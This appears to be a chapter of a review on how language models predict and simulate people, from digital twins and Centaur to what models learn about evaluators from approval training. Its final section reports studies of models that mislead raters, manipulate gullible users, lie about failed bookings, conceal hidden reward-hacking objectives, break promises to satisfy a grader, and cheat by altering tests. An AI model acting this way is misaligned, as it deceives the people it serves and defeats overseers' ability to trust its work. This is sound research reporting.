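Evaluators often have to judge something unfamiliar. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked more than 450 people and a range of models to judge 121 board games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe, before playing them. About 20 people considered each game for each question. One question was how likely the first player was to win, or the game to end in a draw, if both sides played reasonably. The researchers converted the answers into an expected payoff for the first player, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

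As OpenAI's models improved from GPT-4 to o1 and o3, their estimates came closer to people's. With GPT-5, the estimates moved away from people's but kept getting closer to the payoff under perfect play, which Collins and colleagues could estimate for 78 of the games. They compared estimates using R², the share of the variation in one set of numbers that another accounts for. R² with the perfect-play payoff was 0.62 for people, 0.71 for o3 and 0.82 for GPT-5.

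For example, on a three-by-three board where the first player begins with two pieces, that player always wins with perfect play. GPT-5 estimated the payoff at 1.00, while people estimated it at 0.54 on average. Evidently, a model can come to resemble people as its ability approaches theirs, then stop resembling them as it surpasses them. The weakened chess engines, by contrast, imitated people poorly at every strength.

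Collins and colleagues also changed the instruction from reasonable play to optimal play. o3's estimates moved close to the optimum, so it had been making some allowance for ordinary players. GPT-5's estimates barely moved closer to the optimum, and the researchers conclude that it has difficulty estimating how imperfect players would do.

However, the models answered the same questions about the games as the participants did, and were not asked to predict what a novice would say. GPT-5 might estimate a game's payoff at 1.00 and still be able to predict that novices will estimate it at about 0.5, and only the prediction would matter to a model seeking their approval. People also rated how much fun each game would be. More advanced models' ratings were not consistently closer to people's, perhaps because that question has no optimal answer.

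### Expecting people to be rational

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025, first posted in 2024) did ask models to predict people's choices. It used 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10, and at least 15 people had faced each choice. The researchers defined the rational choice as the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff times its probability. The table shows how strongly the models' predictions correlated with the rational choice and with what people chose, when the models reasoned step by step.

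| Model | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's own choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the gamble of higher expected value, so the stronger models predicted far more rational choices than people make. They still predicted people better than the smallest model did, because people often choose the better gamble, but beyond Llama 3 70B the extra rationality barely improved the predictions. Strong chess engines have a similar limitation when they predict human moves, because they predict the good moves but miss the mistakes.

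Changing the point of view made little difference. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to make the choices itself in place of a participant, the correlation with expected value was 0.90. Asking in the third person therefore does not correct over-rationality, which fits with HACHIMI-II needing an explicit prediction of the pupil's error. When GPT-4o predicted what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to what people had chosen, so it could produce less rational choices but did not predict them for people.

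It may have acquired this expectation from people, since psychologists have found that people also tend to assume others act rationally. In a second experiment, models inferred what a person liked from that person's choice among sets of objects. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those that people made from the same choices. Liu and colleagues also suggest that books and articles give models too favorable an impression of human reasoning, because editors have removed many of the mistakes. A model with that impression would expect the rater to read the appendix, and would include the low-flow condition until it learned otherwise from her verdicts.

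Later studies suggest that the tendency toward rational choice has grown, at least in the models' own decisions. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on risky choices. Models trained to reason chose almost rationally, and the wording of the options had little effect on their choices. Conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause of the difference. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that models that think before answering are consistently more rational.

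In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini and colleagues (2026) gave many models experiments that economists and psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. As models became larger or more advanced, their answers to questions about preferences became more humanlike, but on questions about beliefs, the advanced large models often gave the rational answer.

A model that chooses rationally may still predict that people won't, so these results do not settle how newer models predict other people's behavior. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) provides more direct evidence, because its models had to simulate ordinary computer users. GPT-4.1-Nano did this better than the larger GPT-4.1, and extended reasoning gave GPT-5 no advantage. The study suggests that large models produce idealized users, while real users neglect security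 because they are busy with something else. All this evidence is from early 2026 or before, and more capable models have appeared since.

### Missing knowledge or the wrong training

When models imitate less knowledgeable people badly, they may lack an accurate picture of how such people think, or they may have a fairly good picture that prompts and assistant training keep them from using. The evidence favors the second explanation when models fail to match a person's general level of ability, and the first when they fail to reproduce the person's particular mistakes.

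The clearest evidence that a language model can represent a student of low general ability comes from the Brazilian exam, where the same Qwen model produced students who scored about 80% or 38% depending on the procedure around it. Liu and colleagues report that other researchers had already fine-tuned a language model on the human choices in the gambling data, and that it predicted them about as well as purpose-built statistical models did. The over-rational predictions therefore do not reflect a limit on what such a network can learn, though fine-tuning may have supplied knowledge that the model lacked before.

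A model can match a learner's general level and still fail to reproduce their particular mistakes. GPT-4.1 chose the wrong answer in about a third of cases even when it had a description of the misconception and had not been told to play a child. HACHIMI-II, which overcame most of the problem with general level, still missed between 43% and 68% of learners' real errors. No model could have predicted some of these, since a pupil's lucky guess or moment of inattention leaves no trace in earlier answers. But noise cannot explain the results for the fifth-graders, whose difficulties were very consistent from one group of children to another. Even with restricted memory, the best model's correlation with those difficulties was only 0.46, barely above that of random guessing.

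When an evaluator's verdicts are used to train a model, they provide some of the information it lacks about her. Each time the rater approves a summary that omits the low-flow condition, the model gets evidence that she doesn't read appendices. It can use that evidence without losing its own knowledge, just as the students of weak supervisors could learn some of the supervisors' errors while knowing better answers. None of the experiments with simulated pupils measured how many such verdicts a model would need to correct its expectations about one person.

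## Language models predicting particular people

The simulated fifth-graders represented a typical child. To build a digital twin, researchers instead give a model hundreds of facts about one real person and ask it how that person would answer new questions.

Much of the research uses Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and economic preferences. The questions took about two and a half hours to answer on average. A researcher builds each person's twin by prompting the same language model with that person's questions and answers, about 128,000 characters of text. The researcher then adds a new question and asks the model to answer as that person.

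### Three ways to score a twin

Item accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's:

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| / range of the scale.

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For each question, researchers also calculate the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers tend to have twins that did too. They also compare the spread of the twins' answers with the spread of the people's, usually by dividing one standard deviation by the other.

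Suppose four raters score the same summary of the water-filter report on a scale of 1 to 7 and give it 3, 4, 4 and 5. The table compares three models used to predict these scores.

| Model | Predictions | Accuracy | Correlation | Spread relative to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the average | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.917 | None | 0 |
| Right spread, wrong people | 4, 3, 5, 4 | 0.833 | 0 | 1 |
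| Right order, one point too high | 4, 5, 5, 6 | 0.833 | 1 | 1 |

The model that always predicts the average has the highest accuracy, although its predictions don't distinguish between raters. The model whose predictions are always one point too high ranks the raters correctly by strictness, and subtracting one point from each prediction would make them all correct.

Some studies instead calculate the correlation across questions for each person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) point out in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that a model can do well on this measure too by predicting each question's average answer, because some questions get higher answers than others from nearly everyone.

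### Interviews with 1,000 people

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known digital twins of particular people. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society, using a script that sociologists had written. OpenAI's GPT-4o then read each transcript and predicted how the person would answer surveys and behave in experiments. The participants completed the same surveys and experiments twice, two weeks apart.

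On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes, the twins matched the person's answer 68.85% of the time. The participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's headline result, that the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Twins given only a person's age, gender, race and politics scored 71% on the same measure.

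This ratio, like those for other twins, probably overstates how close the model comes to the noise ceiling, because a predictor with no information about the individual would also score well above zero. Park and colleagues later rebuilt the twins with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and in a 2026 revision compared them with such a predictor on 132 of the questions.

| Prediction | Same answer as the participant |
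|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 57.2% |
| Twin with demographics | 58.6% |
| Twin with interview | 68.2% |
| Twin with interview and survey answers | 71.8% |
| Participant, two weeks later | 78.8% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would score about 73% on the headline measure (57.2/78.8), but the twins with the most information closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and the participants' own consistency, so their answers reflected a good deal about individuals. These twins also agreed with their own person more often (73%) than with a copy of the model that had no personal information (64%). Twins with only demographics agreed with their own person less often (61%) than with the copy (75%).

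The interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten, and gave the model some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The original GPT-4o twins were right 97% of the time about a person's marital status, but only 47% of the time about whether that person thought most people can be trusted. A model would probably learn more from such an interview about a rater's life than about which omissions she overlooks.

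The extra information did not make the twins more accurate in five economic games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29, whatever information they were given, while always predicting the average choice was off by 0.28. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by only 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the twins' tendency to choose whatever earns the most, much like the models that predicted people would choose gambles rationally.

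### New questions for the same people

Peng, Gui and colleagues reported a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (September 2025). They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and misinformation, and 1,784 took part. The researchers compared the participants' answers on 164 measures with those of twins built on GPT-4.1.

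| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving a language model hundreds of a person's answers, instead of only demographics, raised its accuracy in simulating that person by 0.002, which was not statistically significant. It also raised the correlation between the simulated and actual answers, but the correlation remained low. The simulated answers varied less than the actual ones on 154 of the 164 measures. On average, they were also closer to the answers of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they represented.

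Accuracy can also understate real improvement. On a measure of how much people felt a lack of control, full personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins became much better at telling who felt less in control than others, but their answers were only slightly closer to the number each person gave.

Ahn and colleagues compared published twins with a predictor that gives everyone the average of other people's answers to the same question. The average was more accurate in all four datasets, including a political survey and a collection of 210 social science experiments. In Twin-2K-500, the twins scored 72.65 out of 100, the average scored 75.56, and the participants' own earlier answers scored 81.63. The twins reached 89% of the participants' consistency, and the average reached 93%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the twins, because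 the average can't be calculated for an entirely new question that nobody has answered. However, a developer can calculate it for pairs of responses that many raters have judged.

### Three studies from 2026

*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tests whether twins' answers have the same statistical properties as people's. It was first posted in January and has since been updated with newer models. Six models averaged between 67.8% and 72.0% accuracy on 17 Twin-2K-500 tasks. Most correlations across people between the twins' answers and the real ones were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks the correlations were no better than chance. The twins overestimated the answers of people who answered low and underestimated those of people who answered high, as a model would if its predictions stayed near the average.

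Much of the error came from competence leakage. One task asks people to estimate the number of African countries after seeing an arbitrary number, which usually pulls their estimates toward it. Twins built on three of the models gave the correct answer, 54, in at least 92.95% of cases. In another task, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own, but for five of the models, between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused it.

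In September, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* introduced statistical substitutability, a measure of whether adding twins lets researchers survey fewer people without losing precision. To meet this standard, a twin must predict who will answer above or below their group's average. In an experiment on how wording affects choices, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for people), but within each group their answers correlated at just 0.003 with those of the people they represented. The median correlation across the experiments from Twin-2K-500 was 0.028.

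The largest possible reduction in variance is roughly the square of this correlation, which is less than 7% even for the best experiment, where the correlation was 0.26. When the researchers simulated studies with 10% fewer participants than planned, the twins never made up for the missing participants at the studies' real sizes.

The November study, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had models read 125 people's Facebook posts and complete a personality questionnaire as each person would. For openness to experience, GPT-4's scores were off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. However, GPT-4's average error was about 1.1 points for the least open quarter of people and only 0.2 for the most open quarter. Two small open models had a slightly lower average error than GPT-4, 0.47, without reading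 any posts. The study tested only GPT-4 and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is better evidence about how average error can mislead than about what current models can do.

### Noise, thin data or poor methods

Twins might predict individuals badly because people are inconsistent, because the data about them lack the relevant facts, or because the models use the data poorly. Ahn and colleagues could separate inconsistency from the other two causes because Twin-2K-500 includes questions that people answered twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that about 61% of the remaining variance was stable across the two occasions and 39% was noise from inconsistent answers. The highest possible correlation with people's deviations from the average is therefore √0.61, or 0.78. The twins' correlation was about 0.23, so noise accounts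 for only a small part of their failure.

The stable part is mostly people's reactions to particular questions. These question-specific differences accounted for 54.8 percentage points of the variance, while a general tendency to answer high or low accounted for 6.4. For the rater, the general tendency would be her overall strictness, and her dislike of bullet points would be a specific difference. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendencies but only a tenth of the specific differences. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the specific differences.

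Limited data explain part of this. The specific differences the twins captured made up 13.4% of the variance on ten questions about support for government policies, but only 0.4% on 29 questions about other matters. People's specific differences were about as large in both sets, so the personal data were probably more relevant to the policy questions. In a separate test on personality questionnaires, Zhang and Ma found that a selection of closely related answers worked nearly as well as a person's full record. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) accordingly proposes a method that learns which of a person's answers to use for each prediction.

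*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) tested digital personas built from a Dutch survey panel. The personas' performance depended more on how people's answers varied than on which model the researchers used. They did best on questions that most people answer alike and for people with common patterns of answers.

Ahn and colleagues also tried a simple statistical formula on the same personal records. It explained 15.35% of the variation around the average in Twin-2K-500, compared with 5.28% for the language model. The formula had an advantage because it learned from other participants' answers to each question, but its result shows that the records contained information the language model did not use. Together, the two results suggest that both the method and the data limit the predictions. The formula left about 46 of the 61 points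 of stable variation unexplained, and it is unclear how many of those a better method could explain from the same records.

Peng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the new studies. They trained a standard machine-learning model on 650 participants' answers to the question, but its predictions still had a correlation below 0.29 with other participants' answers. The twins, which had seen no answers to the question, did as well as that model did when trained on about 180 participants' answers. A language model thus starts with useful knowledge about people, but the records limit how accurate either method can be.

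Fine-tuning on human answers has given mixed results. For the new studies, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 widened the spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the twins then captured less than half as much of the question-specific differences between people. Park and colleagues had more success when they fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on their participants' interviews and survey answers. Their model predicted personality traits as well as Claude Opus 5.5 did when given the same information in a prompt.

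### Whether stronger models have narrowed the gap

Park and colleagues offer the longest comparison, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5. On the General Social Survey, the newer twins were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average. But GPT-4o's answers varied more from run to run, and after correction for this, the two models' accuracy was indistinguishable. The researchers had also changed the prompts between versions. The newer model was not consistently better on the economic games. By comparison, adding interviews and survey answers to the demographic information given to Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by 13 points.

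Other comparisons also show small or uneven gains from newer models. Peng and colleagues' twins did no better with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro than with GPT-4.1, and Ahn and colleagues found that both newer models explained less of the differences between people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* tested predictions of how Democrats and Republicans think the other party sees them. These views should be easier to predict because a person's party is directly relevant. The average correlation rose from 0.190 with GPT-4.1-mini to 0.222 with GPT-5.4, but fell slightly between two versions of Qwen. In Zhang and Ma's study, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 human biases, compared with 7 for two earlier DeepSeek models, while the recent Gemma 4 reproduced only 5.

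These results fit the theoretical point that greater capability can't supply missing facts about a person. A stronger model might still get more out of relevant data, but so far richer data has improved the twins much more than newer models have.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata et al., *Nature*, 2025) introduced Centaur, a single model trained on many people's behavior instead of a separate twin for each person. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Given a description of an experiment and a person's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice. It generally outperformed the models psychologists had built for particular experiments, including at predicting people whose choices were not in its training data.

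Researchers disagree about what this success means. The 2024 preprint of *Centaur* described the model as the first to meet most of the psychologist Allen Newell's criteria for a unified theory of cognition. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) notes that the published version toned down its claims, but he still objects that Centaur leads toward a unified model of "behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that other methods might produce similar results without any claim to explain how people think.

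Critics have also found that Centaur behaves in ways no person could. O'Grady (2025) reports objections in *Science* that it can recall far too many digits and respond with superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such behavior to the model's lack of even the most basic limits of the human mind. It also argues that nobody had severely tested the model, so it is unclear how many effects of interest to psychologists the model can account for.

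In a critique from January 2026, researchers replaced Centaur's task instructions with a command to choose option A. According to Neuroscience News, Centaur still gave the answers that were correct in the original tasks. The researchers concluded that it had learned patterns in the answers without understanding the instructions.

Most of these objections concern emulation, and Centaur could be a good predictor without thinking as people do. But the test with option A is also evidence about prediction, because a person given that instruction would normally follow it. If the rater's employer told her to start checking appendices, a model with Centaur's weakness might keep predicting that she would skip them. Peng and colleagues also tried Centaur as the basis for their twins, and it did worse than GPT-4.1, though they suspect that its older base model or the format of their questions may explain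 the result.

### Predicting one rater's verdicts

The low correlations for survey twins don't show how well a model could predict a rater from a long record of her verdicts, because answering a survey is different from judging an AI's output. Survey questions are usually about the person, so a twin that lacks the relevant fact can only guess. A rater's verdict also depends on the two responses in front of her, which the model can read. And a rater makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, as a chess player does, so her earlier verdicts are more relevant to her next one than a personality test would be.

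Few studies address this directly. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a reward model that uses one person's history to predict which of two AI responses that person will prefer. For comparison, the paper tests an ordinary language model, which is given the person's self-description and the responses they preferred in the past, and is asked to choose between two new responses and explain the choice.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) tested whether models could predict how people rate responses tailored to a particular user. The scores from reward models trained for this task had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well without such training. But the ratings combined the judgments of trained annotators, who agreed with one another only moderately. The paper recommends that users ideally judge the responses themselves,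 and suggests reward models that adapt to each user.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) examined the votes of 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. For each user, the researchers ranked the AI models by that user's votes and compared the result with the ranking from everyone's votes. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.04 with scores from the Bradley–Terry formula and 0.43 with Elo ratings, a scoring system borrowed from chess. Such a large difference between two ways of scoring the same votes suggests that many of the individual rankings were unstable, so some of the apparent disagreement is probably noise. The topics users asked about and their writing style helped predict their rankings, so a model could learn something about a user's preferences from their questions alone.

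## What models learn about evaluators when trained on their approval

A model trained on approval gets more reward for some answers than for others, and it can earn that reward without learning anything about the person who gives it. Unlike a digital twin, it is never asked what a person would answer. If a model starts leaving awkward conditions out of its summaries of the water-filter report, there are three possible explanations.

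The model may have learned to omit conditions as a habit because summaries without them earned more reward. It may instead rely on a belief about evaluators that it can state, such as "raters don't read appendices". Or it may predict, for each draft, whether this rater would notice what is missing. Only this prediction comes close to simulating her. All three can produce the same summaries in ordinary training, but they lead to different behavior when something changes.

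| Reason for the omission | The model learns that raters now read appendices | A new kind of condition comes up, which this rater would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Learned habit | It keeps omitting conditions until its rewards change | It omits the condition |
| Belief about raters | It starts including conditions | It omits the condition, because the belief covers all appendices |
| Case-by-case prediction | It starts including conditions | It includes the condition |

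### Approval of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training on approval affected people's ability to spot wrong answers. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

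For the story questions, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general chat preferences and one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model on them. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

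They then had people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question and could consult the story. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests.

| | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved | Evaluators' overall error rate |
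|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Stories, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The answers were hardly more accurate after training. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and tested them slightly more, so they had not become lazier. The trained models argued more coherently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, although the model had never seen those tests.

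Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict people's tests. A simpler explanation is that a program that passes two easy tests is likely to pass other easy tests. People's verdicts correlated with the two-test rule at 0.59, almost as strongly as with each other (0.63), but with real correctness at only 0.49. So a very crude description of the evaluators, supplied by the researchers, was enough to train a model that misled them.

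The story results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, or word fragments, during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened story did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story. Since the model usually could not work out the right answer and the reward models could not check it, the main thing they could reward was a persuasive argument.

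Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full story, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, so the missing text alone does not explain the original result. The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the information, because real evaluators often cannot check everything either.

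The critique did not repeat the human evaluations, and its objections to the programming experiment are milder. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a length limit may have encouraged dense code. People did approve more wrong answers after training, but the story experiments mainly show what happens when models cannot find the correct answers. In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval, and the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

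### Finding a blind spot by trial and error

A model can learn to exploit an evaluator's blind spot without representing the evaluator. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely.

Suppose the model writes eight summaries of the filter report, four that include the low-flow condition and four that omit it. The rater approves three of the four that omit it and two of the four that include it. The average score is 0.625, so each approved summary gets about +0.77 and each rejected one about −1.29. The total is +1.03 for the summaries that omit the condition and −1.03 for those that include it. If the omission is what the favored summaries have in common, training shifts the model toward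 omitting the condition, even if the model has no information about why the rater preferred them.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes how a trait of an AI judge, such as a preference, can pass to a model that receives only one number per answer. The paper finds that the trait passes to the model even when it accounts for only 0.4% to 4% of the judges' total effect.

A habit learned this way is enough to explain the results for stories and programs. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The same kind of probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that others had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing. That would make sense if the model had no internal record that its program was wrong, though the probe may have missed it.

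The researchers could have tested whether the model was acting on a belief or out of habit by telling it that evaluators would now run a full set of tests. If it was acting out of habit, it would have written the same kind of program as before. They could have tested for case-by-case prediction by checking whether the model left errors only where a particular evaluator's tests would miss them.

### Sorting users into kinds

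A model can also learn to treat some people differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a language model to simulate users and rate their conversations with a chatbot, and repeatedly trained the chatbot on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. Their main chatbot, Llama 3 8B, had already had safety training.

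In one setting, users described a problem such as gambling or smoking. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the behavior, and the others rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage the behavior in those users while still advising the other 98% appropriately. It could identify the 2% because their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot.

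This might mean that the chatbot already had an idea of how gullible people react. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, Williams and colleagues therefore made favorite color the only difference between the descriptions. Users who liked red rewarded encouragement, and users who liked blue didn't. The chatbot learned the harmful behavior faster than it had from descriptions of gullible people. Favorite color doesn't indicate gullibility, so the chatbot must have learned the connection from the rewards.

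In another version, both kinds of user began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by their later messages. It made more mistakes, giving harmful answers in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded such answers and 20% of conversations with users who didn't.

A model can gain from such behavior without being sure which kind of user it faces. Suppose encouragement gains 2 points of reward from a user who likes it and loses 1 point with anyone else. Encouraging the user then raises the expected reward whenever the chance that the user likes it is above one in three. If only 2% of users like it, a clue must be about 25 times as common among them as among other users to raise the chance that far, which amounts to less than 5 bits of information about the person.

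The chatbot had sorted people into two kinds, which is much less than simulating any one of them. The experiment had only two ways of giving feedback, so the chatbot had little reward for learning more. The color result looks like a habit tied to a cue. Researchers could test this by showing the trained chatbot a sign of gullibility that never appeared in training. The chatbot would respond to the new sign if it had learned a general belief about gullible users, but not if it had only learned a habit tied to the color red.

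Asking the chatbot for its reasons would be a poor test. When Williams and colleagues had a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They had not used written reasoning in training, and they call these justifications "motivated reasoning". The model may have been making up reasons for a habit, much as the people in Wu's experiment defended answers they had not chosen.

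In another setting, a chatbot's booking tool had failed, and the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had an AI judge remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned, again by trial and error, to talk users out of making one, which the judge often failed to recognize as harmful.

All these users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic. Paid raters are also harder to target than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer. It can exploit only rater mistakes that raise its ratings on average, though these can be enough for flattery to improve its ratings.

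### Beliefs supplied by documents

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model beliefs about its evaluators and tested whether it would act on them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, they made up 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented articles, memos and research abstracts describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and gave it no reward for exploiting the other five.

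The documents alone had little effect on the model's behavior. After the further training, it also exploited the five held-out errors much more often. Learning to add chocolate to recipes would not by itself lead the model to exploit an unrelated error it had only read about, but a general habit of adding odd details might. To test this, the researchers repeated the training without the documents. That model exploited reward-model errors much less, which shows that the information in the documents mattered.

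Marks and colleagues also tested errors outside the 52. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered preference of reward models, and asked a question about a different article. The model sometimes followed the new preference in its answer. It did so less often when the article attributed the preference to someone else, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers, so it was not merely following any suggestion it read.

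These results are good evidence that a model can act on a general belief about its evaluator. But the researchers supplied the belief, and each error followed a simple rule that the model could apply without predicting the score of any particular answer. The experiment does not show that a model would discover such errors from its rewards and put them into words. A model might pick up some of these beliefs by reading about measured biases in human raters.

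*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B. The model exploited the held-out errors too when it was trained on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, but not when it was trained only to imitate high-scoring answers. Both versions had learned about the errors from the same documents, so whether the model acted on its beliefs depended on how the researchers trained it afterwards.

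A component of the model's internal activity also became active both when the model exploited several quite different errors and when it read the documents describing them. This suggests a shared mechanism rather than separate habits, though the component also responded to unrelated technical text.

At first, when asked about its odd behavior, this model correctly attributed it to the supposed errors of reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained it to hide this reason. After that, it almost never mentioned the errors, even under persistent questioning, but it kept exploiting them. So a model may act on a belief about its evaluator without admitting it. It may also state a belief that had no effect on its behavior.

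Researchers could distinguish a general belief from prediction by replacing the documents with a record of one evaluator's verdicts, without stating any rule. If the model exploited that evaluator's errors on new answers, it would have had to infer those errors from the record. If it also correctly predicted exceptions to the evaluator's usual pattern, a general belief would not be enough to explain its behavior.

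### Contrasting beliefs about graders and users

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI applied a similar method to OpenAI's o3, a model from a large commercial training run. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used versions of o3 saved at four stages of a run that trained its capabilities, without safety training. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards, so a model that earns high rewards purely by habit does not count. The grader here is an automated process that scores the model's work, not a person.

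The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader preferred a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers chose styles with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks, and measured how much more often each copy used the style its grader supposedly liked.

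The documents had to give the grader and users conflicting preferences. In earlier trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that others shared it. A model that adopted the grader's favorite style might therefore have been trying to please users.

Later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 coding tests. This was true whether the documents put the grader in conflict with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents put those three in conflict with one another, the results changed much less during training. The trend toward the grader was strong on some tests and weak or uncertain on others.

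A second experiment tested the model's honesty. To get access to a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that the task required. In the documents for one copy of the model, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the documents for the other copy, these preferences were swapped. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

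| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were higher when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task, about twice as high for the early version and nearly 70 times as high for the late version. A fixed habit cannot explain the difference between the two copies of the late version, because both had the same history of rewards. Without any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as the copy in the 87% condition, which is consistent with the model already acting as if its grader rewarded finished work.

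Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by changing the tests. This training raised the average shift toward the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned cheating, so rewarding the models for one way of cheating had made them more responsive to a grader's preferences in general.

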